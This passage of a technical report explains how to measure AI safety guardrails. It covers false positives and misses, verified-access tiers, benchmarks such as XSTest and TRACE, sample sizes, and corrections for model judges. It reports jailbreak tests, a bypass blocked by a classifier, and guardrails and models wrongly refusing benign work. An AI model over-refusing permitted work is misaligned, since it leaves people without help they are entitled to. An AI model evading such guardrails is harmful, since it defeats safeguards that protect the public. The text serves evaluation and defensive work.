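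- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), which they also block for now.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of the margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which the classifiers aren't meant to block but sometimes do.

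The margin also gives some protection against people who try to get around the classifier. Many of their methods have only a small effect, so they get requests inside the margin past the classifier but none of the dangerous ones beyond it.

The cost rule explains why a company might want a wide margin. Suppose a disaster would be as bad as 10 billion wrong flags, and each harmful request that gets through has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. A miss is then as bad, on average, as 10,000 wrong flags. Under the rule, the company should flag any request with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all of those flags would be mistakes.

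Anthropic bases its argument on evidence that such a disaster is possible. It found in tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biological weapons, including capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It also argues that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

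The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. If a weaker model or a textbook would have helped the attacker almost as much, the added chance of disaster might be one in a billion. A miss would then be only as bad as 10 wrong flags, and the threshold would rise from 0.01% to 9%. So the dispute over the margin is largely about how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

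Anthropic's June 2026 update to its cybersecurity classifier made false positives more common in routine coding, and its direct safety benefit looks small. The new classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, a bypass that Amazon's researchers had used to find software vulnerabilities with Fable. But Fable seems to have added little, since Anthropic's own testing found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also described the exposed behavior as routine defensive work. Blocking it may still have been sensible, because the US government had suspended exports of the model over the researchers' report.

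The false positives caused by this margin do more than annoy users. They occur in work where a stronger model would help most, and delays to vaccines and software repairs harm other people too, so C_FP isn't always small. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash at launch over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

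High stakes justify flagging a doubtful request about growing a pathogen, but not a question about giraffes, whose chance of being harmful is below any sensible threshold. At launch, Fable blocked harmless requests both because of its safety margin and because its detector was crude, and the August update suggests that the detector accounted for much of the blocking.

### Different thresholds for different people

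Even a perfect detector can't distinguish some requests by their text alone. A penetration tester and a criminal may use the same words to ask for help breaking into the same kind of server. The requests differ in who is asking and whether the server's owner agreed, but a detector that sees only the words must give both the same score.

Verified-access programs supply that missing information. Suppose a certain request is five times as common among attackers as among legitimate users. If one in 100 people who send security requests is an attacker, the request has a 4.8% chance of being hostile. If only one in 10,000 vetted professionals is an attacker, the same request from that group has a 0.05% chance of being hostile. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail should block the request from the general group and allow it from the vetted professionals. A professional also loses more from a wrong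 flag, so the threshold for that group should be higher.

By May 2025, before Fable, Anthropic was already exempting some manually vetted users from its weapons classifiers. The company now sells essentially the same model under two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to approved users.

For security work, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October. The details below come from Anthropic's current help page.

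| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, building exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None; the US government helps review |

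Each tier permits work that the one below it doesn't, so the tiers change the rules as well as the threshold. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are banned in every tier. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

A vetted group has a low base rate only while the vetting works. Anyone who steals an approved account gets its looser threshold, so Anthropic requires stronger login security from members, and higher tiers must meet further requirements, such as background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic also normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access.

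Biology has similar programs. Life scientists can apply to use Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends this access to the newest version. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons.

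AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon. But some honest users can't qualify. An independent penetration tester can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover offensive testing. A small firm without an established industry credential needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers, among other evidence. Anthropic says it may also reject organizations because of the legal environment where they operate, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

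Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that such programs let AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The concern is strongest for people who are hard to verify, such as students and hobbyists. Most of them are harmless, but they stay in the general group and face its threshold.

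## Testing for false positives before release

Before release, an operator can estimate a guardrail's false-positive rate by running it on outputs that people have judged acceptable and counting how many it flags. These outputs should come from the model the guardrail will protect, because two models can answer the same harmless prompt very differently. Many published tests run guardrails only on prompts, so their false-positive rates apply to input checks.

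The choice of test material matters just as much. Hard sets contain harmless requests that look harmful, while samples of ordinary traffic contain typical requests.

### Hard sets

XSTest, the best-known hard set, was written by hand by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including questions about historical events and prompts containing words with two meanings. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which presents the ARBITER detector, gives the example of a prompt that uses "kill" to mean ending a computer process. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts, which expose a detector that avoids false positives by passing everything.

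OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger because language models wrote its prompts. The models generated harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Other models then filtered out any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones.

Researchers still use both sets. Islam and colleagues tested LR-Guard on XSTest in October 2026, and *PGuard*, published in November, reports results on both.

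Some newer tests match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, much like the safe twins in the test of Caper. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used such pairs to test detectors that read a model's activations. Its main detectors blocked few harmless requests on one benchmark, but with thresholds carried over from other data, they blocked most of the matched harmless requests.

### Why rates from different sets can't be compared

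A hard test set can show which harmless requests confuse a detector, but not how often users will meet a false positive, because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on 100 harmful requests, 100 difficult harmless ones from OR-Bench and 100 they describe as ordinary.

| Detector | Harmful requests blocked | Hard harmless requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
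|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 76 | 14 |

WildGuard's false-positive rate is six times as high on the hard set as on the ordinary one. The 13% rate on the ordinary set isn't an estimate for a live service either, because those requests also come from OR-Bench.

No fixed ratio converts a detector's flag rate on hard sets into its rate on everyday use. *PGuard* compares detectors on two hard sets and two collections meant to represent harmless everyday use: Alpaca's general instructions and WildChat's real conversations. The table shows the share of questions each detector flagged.

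| Detector | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PGuard, running averages | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |

WildGuard has the lowest rate of the four on XSTest and WildChat but the highest on OR-Bench and Alpaca. YuFeng-XGuard, a detector from Alibaba, flagged about 34 times as many questions in WildChat as in OR-Bench, so the rate on a hard set isn't a reliable upper limit. WildGuard's 8.6% on OR-Bench also differs from both figures Zhang and colleagues report, probably because the two teams used different parts of the benchmark.

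Thresholds also carry over poorly from one collection of prompts to another. In their study of layered safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable detector to flag 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, and found that this rate didn't hold on other harmless collections. One of their probes was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a detector may be reacting to writing style, so its false-positive rate could change when users write differently.

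The best sample of ordinary use comes from the service itself, or from a similar one if the service is new. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard against broken access control in web applications, tested the guard on harmless actions written by hand, a recorded session and an automated web browser. None of the three produced false positives, but the browser reached parts of the application that the synthetic data had left out. A guard that was too strict about those parts would have passed the synthetic test and then blocked real users.

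### Fewer flags on answers than on questions

On everyday material, PGuard, the detector that reads the protected model's activations, flagged answers less often than questions. Averaged over Alpaca and WildChat, its six versions flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of questions and 2.32% to 2.80% of answers. This fits Li and Zhan's argument for judging answers instead of questions.

The averages hide a large difference between the two collections. The running-average version in the table flagged 0.24% of Alpaca's questions and 0.21% of its answers, compared with 7.43% and 4.43% of WildChat's. Its average for questions, 3.83%, is far from the rate for either collection. On a service with 90% Alpaca-like traffic and 10% WildChat-like traffic, it would flag about 1% of questions.

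Some of the WildChat flags may also be correct, because a collection of real conversations will include harmful requests unless someone removes them. If any remain, the share of conversations flagged is not a false-positive rate, since it may include correct flags.

Checking answers sometimes produces more flags than checking questions. On OR-Bench, the same version flagged 2.2% of questions and 6.5% of answers. An operator who checks both has to count every exchange that either check stops. On WildChat, that would be between 7.4% of exchanges, if every flagged answer followed a flagged question, and 11.9%, if none did.

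### TRACE

*TRACE*, published in August 2026, tests detectors on prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers. It uses 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, with the unsafe ones from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, and the safe ones from WildChat. Four models, two of them modified to stop refusing, responded to the prompts, producing 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three other models labeled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote and quoted evidence for their labels. People reviewed the items where none of the majority's quotations matched the text.

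The 18 detectors had an average F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on reasoning. Reasoning is harder to classify partly because it can describe a harmful method before the model decides to refuse. Whether an output guardrail is right to flag such reasoning depends on whether anyone sees it, since stopping the exchange achieves nothing if the user sees only the refusal.

The detectors made very different kinds of mistakes. Google's ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe material much more often than they missed unsafe material, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard did the opposite. These detectors had the best balance:

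| Material | Detector | Safe items flagged | Unsafe items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard, 8B | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Answers | YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 14.8% | 10.6% |

YuFeng-XGuard's precision on answers was 83% in TRACE, where 45% of the answers are unsafe. If its error rates stayed the same but only one answer in 100 were unsafe, its precision would be about 6%.

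The false-positive rate might also differ on a live service, because TRACE's safe answers include refusals of dangerous requests, which would be much rarer on most services. An operator would learn more from separate rates for refusals and ordinary answers.

### Few false positives, many misses

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 1,100 harmful medical queries, about subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and 1,000 harmless questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each detector received only the query or question. The shares of harmful queries below come from the paper's counts. For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, they are slightly lower than the paper's printed percentages.

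| Detector | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 46.0% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's filter blocked two of the 1,000 exam questions, but it let through 594 of the 1,100 harmful queries. A company that published only the first result would make the filter look better than it is.

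If one query in 1,000 were harmful, about 19% of the OpenAI filter's blocks would be correct, compared with 1.3% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard would catch twice as many harmful queries but wrongly block 37 times as many harmless ones.

Exam questions are also a fairly easy test, since few of them sound like requests for help with poisoning. Doctors' real questions can sound much more like such requests. Li and colleagues give examples of clinical questions that Llama Guard wrongly rejected, including one about which drugs relieve severe breathing distress in dying patients. A hospital should add questions like that to its test and report the results for them separately.

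### Unit 42's comparison of platforms

Unit 42's 2025 tests of three commercial platforms show how much the overall false positive rate depends on the mix of prompts. The 1,000 harmless prompts covered photography, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code, and a few used words such as "drugs" in innocent ways. Platform 3's input filter blocked 131 of them, of which 95 were mathematics questions. A tutoring company could therefore see a much higher false positive rate than a photo agency using the same filter.

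Platform 2 offered a much better trade-off. Its input filter blocked 112 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, almost as many as Platform 3's 114, but only six harmless prompts. All six were requests to review code, as was the one harmless prompt that Platform 1 blocked. Code review was the only category in which all three filters blocked harmless prompts, so a company that makes a coding assistant should include many code review requests in its tests.

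Unit 42's parent company sells AI security products and promotes them in the same article, so Unit 42 has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in the platforms' built-in filters. It also withheld the platforms' names, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. Some of its figures conflict. It reports that Platform 1 blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreak prompts and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Such discrepancies are too small to explain the broad differences between the platforms, but small differences deserve little weight.

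### How much of the refusing does the guardrail do?

To test the output filters alone, Unit 42 switched off the input filters and sent all 123 jailbreak prompts to the model, which was the same on every platform. The model refused 109 and gave harmful replies to the other 14. The output filters blocked nine of those replies on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and eight on Platform 3. Platform 1 therefore stopped 118 of the 123 attacks, or 96%, but its output filter blocked only 64% of the harmful replies that reached it.

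Zhang and colleagues show how unstable a guardrail's share of refusals can be. When their guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed notice in place of the model's reply, so they counted exact matches to that notice as blocks. They then used another model to identify refusals among the remaining replies, and calculated the guardrail's share by dividing its blocks by all refusals. The table gives results for WildGuard with two open models, per 100 harmful requests.

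| What the detector read | Guardrail's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because it couldn't read the form the request came in | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can occur only in a test, because a deployed guardrail never receives the plain request that a disguised prompt hides. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluation software can accidentally give the guardrail that plain request when it stores one version of each prompt and uses it everywhere. A published success rate could then describe a guardrail that nobody can deploy, because it relies on text that is unavailable in real use.

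The share of refusals still doesn't show how many harmful answers the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. To find out, the tester has to send the same requests to the model without the guardrail. WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised requests for both models. Without it, one model gave five harmful answers and the other gave 45, so those are the numbers WildGuard prevented.

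In a similar case from the medical study, adding Llama Guard to Llama 3.1 reduced unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1% of the harmful queries. But the score for safe and helpful answers fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the guardrail just blocked requests, whereas the model alone often declined safely and suggested where to get help.

The same comparison works for false positives. Suppose a model without a guardrail refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts. With an input check added, the check blocks 35 of those 1,000 prompts and the model refuses another ten, for a total of 45. The check's false-positive rate is 3.5%, but the model would have refused 20 of those 35 prompts anyway. Adding the check therefore blocks 15 prompts that the model would have answered, or 1.5%. Attributing every refusal to the guardrail would give 4.5%.

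The difference between the two runs also includes some random variation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated unguarded runs, as many as 28 of 100 individual verdicts changed, although the total number of harmful answers changed by at most seven. Repeating the unguarded run shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

A guardrail that flags none of 100 harmless outputs may still have a false-positive rate of 2%. If a guardrail flags none of n independent harmless outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. An operator who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 harmless outputs with no flags, or more if any are flagged.

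| False positives found | Cases needed for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,760 |

A good guardrail can easily fail the smallest version of this test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of flagging none of the 3,000 cases. A test with 20,000 cases would have about a 79% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.1%.

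*BACGUARD* reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and gives an upper limit of 0.22% on the false positive rate. The 3/n rule gives 0.17%. The paper's figure fits a two-sided interval, which is stricter because it leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side. Both calculations assume independent cases, but a traffic generator produced these requests. If many were near-copies, they provide less information than 1,732 independent requests would. Likewise, 30 rewordings of each of 100 prompts provide less information than 3,000 independent cases.

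The well-known hard sets are too small to establish very low false positive rates. If a detector flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the upper limit on its false positive rate for prompts of that kind would still be 1.2%. LR-Guard's 4.0% and ARBITER's 4.8% correspond to 10 and 12 flags out of 250, so the difference that Islam and colleagues present as an improvement is two prompts.

The operator needs the full sample size for each group they want to make a claim about. A test with 3,000 harmless outputs, 50 of them about biology, could show an overall false positive rate below 0.1% while the rate for biology was as high as 6%.

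A result of zero false positives can also mean that the detector isn't receiving readable input. When Zhang and colleagues sent requests in a form that two of their detectors couldn't read, neither detector blocked any of 200 harmless requests or any of 100 harmful ones. Every test for false positives should therefore include some outputs that the guardrail must flag.

### Disputed labels

A large sample doesn't correct for wrong labels. Suppose 1% of 3,000 outputs labeled harmless are unacceptable. A perfect guardrail would flag those 30 outputs, and the operator would measure a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% they hoped to show. To measure a rate that low, the operator needs labels with an even lower error rate.

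According to Unit 42's summary, Platform 2's output filter wrongly blocked two answers to harmless prompts, but a closer review in the same article found only one block and judged that answer harmful. With so few flags, relabeling one or two can change the result completely, so people should review every flagged case before the operator publishes a rate. Reviewers who know the guardrail flagged a case may be inclined to agree, so it helps to mix in some unflagged cases and hide which ones were flagged.

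Some labels in public test sets are disputed because operators' policies differ. In one TRACE example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. TRACE counts this as a false positive, but a bank that doesn't let its assistant discuss investments would want the flag. An operator should relabel at least part of any public test set under its own policy before relying on the resulting false positive rate.

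Labels from language models may also favor detectors built on related models. *TRACE* acknowledges that some errors may remain in its labels, and one of its three labeling models belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family. Several of the highest-scoring detectors are also built on Qwen models. They may simply be better, as *TRACE* suggests, but some of their advantage could come from sharing the Qwen labeler's biases.

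### Test sets seen in training

A detector may also do well because its developers trained it on the test material. Octopus, one of TRACE's 18 detectors, was trained on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, the source of TRACE's unsafe prompts. This could raise its recall on those prompts, but its F1 on prompts was still only 82.6, lower than that of several detectors with no known advantage of this kind, such as PolyGuard at 91.2.

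Training a detector on the harmless prompts used to test it would make its measured false-positive rate too low. A detector trained to treat XSTest's question about killing a computer process as safe may still flag a similar question about a different program. XSTest has been public since 2023, so its prompts could be in the training data of any recent detector, or of the general model it was built on.

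A detector can perform better on test prompts that resemble its training data, even if those exact prompts weren't in the training data. LR-Guard, for example, wrongly flagged far fewer new prompts from the collection it was trained on than prompts from another collection.

Developers can search their training data for test prompts and close rewordings of them. Operators who buy a detector usually can't, but they can write new prompts in the style of a public set of hard prompts and keep them private. If a detector flags 1% of the public prompts and 10% of equally difficult new ones, the operator should plan for 10% on prompts of that kind. Once a developer has used the new prompts to fix the detector, the operator needs another set to test the fix.

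## Measuring precision on live traffic

Live traffic gives an operator new cases every day, in the mix that users actually produce. But it arrives without labels, and acceptable outputs outnumber unacceptable ones so heavily that a random sample contains almost nothing the guardrail should stop. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Run the guardrail on live traffic without letting it act (a shadow deployment).
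2. Turn it on for a small share of users.
3. Have people label a random sample of flags, to estimate precision.
4. Have people label a sample of unflagged outputs, to estimate recall.
5. Repeat the measurement after every change to the detector, the threshold, the policy or the protected model.

### Shadow deployment

False positives do no harm in a shadow deployment, so the operator can try a threshold that may be much too low. If the system stores scores as well as verdicts, the operator can later calculate how many outputs any other threshold would have flagged. Anthropic ran its probe-based weapons classifier this way for a month.

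Any existing guardrail should stay on, because the new one doesn't block any outputs yet. The new guardrail should check outputs before the old one removes any. Otherwise it never receives the clearest violations, and its measured precision will be lower than if it ran alone.

If a guardrail cuts replies off partway, a shadow deployment also makes its flags easier to judge. A reviewer who reads the whole lesson on database attacks can tell that a flag on the unsafe code was a mistake. If the guardrail had cut the lesson off, the stored reply would end at the code, and the reviewer might well call the same flag correct.

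A shadow deployment can't show how people and agents react to a block. After a guardrail wrongly blocks one command, an agent may try four similar commands and have those wrongly blocked too. In a shadow deployment, the first command succeeds, so the agent never tries the other four, and the operator records one false positive instead of five.

### Release to a small share of users

The operator can measure those reactions by turning the guardrail on for a few percent of users, chosen at random, and keeping it running in shadow for everyone else. Assigning users is better than assigning individual requests, because a blocked user who tried again might otherwise land in the shadow group. If flags jump in both groups on the same day, the traffic has probably changed. Blocking is the probable cause if users in the first group abandon more tasks than the others.

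Running a guardrail on a small share of users produces few flags. If it would flag 2,000 of a service's million daily outputs, running it for 1% of users produces about 20 flags a day. If six of those 20 are correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 15% to 52%. Collecting 400 flags would take 20 days with 1% of users, or two days with 10%.

### Precision from a sample of flags

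After the full release, reviewers label a random sample of 400 of one day's 2,000 flags and find that 120 were right. Precision is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 35%. At that rate, about 600 of the 2,000 flags were right and 1,400 were wrong. Nearly all of the million outputs were acceptable, so the false-positive rate is about 0.14%.

That interval is too narrow if many of the flags are near-copies, for example because one customer's script caused 500 of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by drawing whole papers at random with replacement and recalculating the result. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. An operator can resample users in the same way.

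A random sample may also contain too few of the flags the operator cares most about. If 1,800 of the 2,000 flags concern cybersecurity and 200 concern biology, a random sample of 400 will include only about 40 biology flags. The operator could instead review 200 of each. Suppose 56 of the cybersecurity flags (28%) and 96 of the biology flags (48%) are right. Pooling them gives 152 out of 400, or 38%, which is too high because biology makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of all flags. Weighting each group by its true share gives an estimated precision of 0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 48% = 30%.

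### Recall from outputs the guardrail passed

Misses are much harder to measure. The guardrail passed 998,000 outputs that day. Reviewers labeled a random 5,000 of them and found one violation, which implies about 200 misses in total and a recall of 600 / 800, or 75%. But one violation in 5,000 is compatible with anything from about five misses to about 1,100, so the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 35% to 99%. Even if reviewers had found no violations, there could still have been about 600 misses by the 3/n rule, which would put recall at 50%.

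Reviewers find more misses if they focus on outputs just below the threshold, where misses are usually most likely. Suppose 8,000 of the unflagged outputs scored close to the threshold and 990,000 scored well below it. Reviewers label 1,000 from the first group and find 22 violations, then label 4,000 from the second and find none. Each output in the first sample represents eight outputs, so it gets a weight of 8, and the estimate is 22 × 8 = 176 misses. Without the weights, 22 violations in 5,000 labels would imply about 4,400 misses and a recall of 12%.

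The table compares the two ways of sampling at two sample sizes. The intervals don't include the uncertainty in the count of 600 correct flags, so the true intervals are a little wider.

| Labels | How reviewers chose the outputs | Violations found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | At random | 1 | 75% | 35–99% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 near the threshold, 4,000 far below | 22 and 0 | 77% | 35–84% |
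| 21,000 | At random | 4 | 76% | 55–92% |
| 21,000 | 1,000 near the threshold, 20,000 far below | 22 and 0 | 77% | 61–84% |

With 5,000 labels, weighted sampling rules out the highest values for recall but doesn't raise the lower end of the interval. The lower end depends on the 990,000 low-scoring outputs, where each labeled output represents about 248. Finding one violation among those labeled outputs would cut the estimated recall from 77% to 59%. Some common formulas for weighted samples calculate the margin of error from the variation within each group, so a group with no violations in its sample adds no uncertainty. Here, those formulas would give a narrow interval that leaves out the main source of uncertainty, the low-scoring group.

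### Errors in the labels

All of this assumes the reviewers are right. Suppose two people independently label the same 400 flags. Both call 90 of them right and 250 wrong, and they disagree about the other 60. They agree on 85% of the flags, but precision could be from 22.5% to 37.5%, depending on how the operator settles the disagreements. That range is wider than the sampling interval. Labeling more flags won't narrow it, though a clearer policy might.

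Reviewer errors distort estimates most in the search for misses. If reviewers wrongly call one acceptable output in 1,000 a violation, 5,000 unflagged outputs will yield about five false violations alongside the real one. The operator would then estimate 1,200 misses instead of 200, and recall of 33% instead of 75%. At least one more person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

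As in tests before release, reviewers shouldn't see the guardrail's verdict. They also shouldn't see the verdict of a model judge, a language model that labels outputs in place of people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended products exist, and acknowledges that its labeling form showed people the judge's verdict, which biased their labels toward it. This bias makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

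### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can label all 2,000 flags for far less than people would charge, but its raw figure is biased. Let q₁ be the share of right flags that the judge calls right, q₀ the share of wrong flags that it calls wrong, and θ the true precision. The judge then calls this share of flags right:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

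θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that the bias can go either way. A judge with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 80% overstates any precision below 67% and understates any above it. At 67%, its two kinds of error cancel out. The judge in the recommender study made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, so its 24 errors shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. Such a judge can give a fairly good average but be a poor guide to individual cases, and the average gets worse if the mix of cases changes.

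In the worked example, the operator runs the judge on the 400 flags that people have already labeled. The judge matches their labels on 108 of the 120 right flags (90%) and 224 of the 280 wrong ones (80%), and classifies 41% of the 400 as right. It classifies 38% of the other 1,600 flags as right. The correction gives an estimated precision of (0.38 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or about 26%, for those 1,600 flags.

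Before using this number, the operator should work out its margin of error, which has to include the uncertainty in q₁ and q₀. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of flags that only the judge labeled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of flags that people labeled as right and as wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes in its derivation that the two sets are independent, so this calculation keeps the 400 flags separate from the 1,600.

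Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's verdicts on the two sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

θ = human estimate + λ × (judge's share on unlabeled flags − judge's share on labeled flags)

The operator chooses λ to minimize the variance. Here λ is about 0.49, so the estimate is 30% + 0.49 × (38% − 41%), or 28.5%.

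| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,600 flags | 38% | ±2.4 points, but biased |
| People alone, 400 flags | 30% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen | 26% | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | 28.5% | ±3.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. PPI++ does better than either, with about the same margin of error as 600 human labels would give. That saves a useful number of human labels, though a modest one for 1,600 extra verdicts.

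It is easier to see where the gain comes from with a related estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its comparison of methods. When the judge called a flag right, people agreed 66% of the time. When it called a flag wrong, people thought the flag was right 5% of the time. The estimator applies these rates to the judge's verdicts on all 1,600 flags. The judge called 38% of them right and 62% wrong, so the estimated precision is 0.38 × 66% + 0.62 × 5%, or about 28%.

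Lee and colleagues emphasize a different advantage of Rogan and Gladen's method, which is that it can track a change in precision without new human labels. Suppose the true precision falls to 15% the next month and the operator collects no new labels. The judge now marks 30.5% of flags as right. The Rogan–Gladen formula converts this to the correct 15%. PPI++ gives about 25%, because it still starts from last month's 30%. PPI++ works only if the labeled flags are a random sample of the traffic being measured.

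The advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists this among the limitations of its correction, which assumes that one pair of error rates holds across 65,704 comparisons. A judge that does well on coding questions may do badly when an update brings in more biology questions. Collecting new labels every month is therefore safer, and with new labels PPI++ is usually the better method.

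If the operator uses Rogan and Gladen's method, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labeled examples of each type, then collecting more of the type that adds more uncertainty. In the example, errors on wrong flags add about six times as much variance as errors on right ones.

### Why the correction fails for rare misses

A model judge could also read all 998,000 unflagged outputs to find missed violations, but most of its reports may be wrong. Suppose it catches 90% of the 200 violations among them and mislabels 0.1% of the acceptable outputs as violations. It will report about 1,180 violations, of which 180 are real.

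The correction has to subtract the roughly 1,000 outputs that the judge wrongly flags. If the operator estimates the judge's false-positive rate at 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the correction subtracts about 1,200, and the estimated number of misses becomes negative. Telling those two rates apart would take around 100,000 human labels.

This also happened in the recommender study, where one dataset had only three human-labeled examples of products that didn't exist, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. A judge that misses nearly everything causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge on live conversations with an agent that handles transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, although people had confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could estimate the defect rate from its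 output. Where the judge did flag something, correcting for its low recall raised the estimated defect rate three- to sixfold, which the paper presents as a rough illustration.

Letting the judge choose what people read works better. Reviewers who check the judge's 1,180 reports will find the 180 real violations, so the guardrail's recall is at most 600 / 780, or 77%. They still need to check a random sample of the remaining outputs for violations that both the guardrail and the judge missed. There may be many of these if the two are similar models.

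### Appeals, overrides, retries and complaints

Users also supply evidence of wrong flags, at no cost to the operator. This evidence arrives quickly, but each kind misses some wrong flags and includes some cases that aren't wrong flags.

| Signal | Wrong flags it leaves out | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Those that aren't worth the user's time | Rule-breakers hoping for a lenient reviewer |
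| Overrides | Those where the user can't override or gives up | Habitual approval |
| Retries | Those where the user leaves | Attackers trying new wordings |
| Complaints | Those the user never notices | Anger about the policy itself |

If users appeal 40 of the day's 2,000 flags and 30 appeals succeed, the operator knows that at least 30 flags were wrong. Neither the share of appeals that succeeded (75%) nor the share of flags overturned on appeal (1.5%) is a reliable estimate of the share of all flags that were wrong. Based on the random sample, about 1,400 flags were wrong, so about 98% of wrong flags led to no successful appeal.

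When a user trivially rewords a blocked request and it gets through, the guardrail has given opposite verdicts on the same content. One of them was an error, but the retry alone doesn't show which. Code changes after a reviewer's comment are a similarly weak measure of whether the comment was right.

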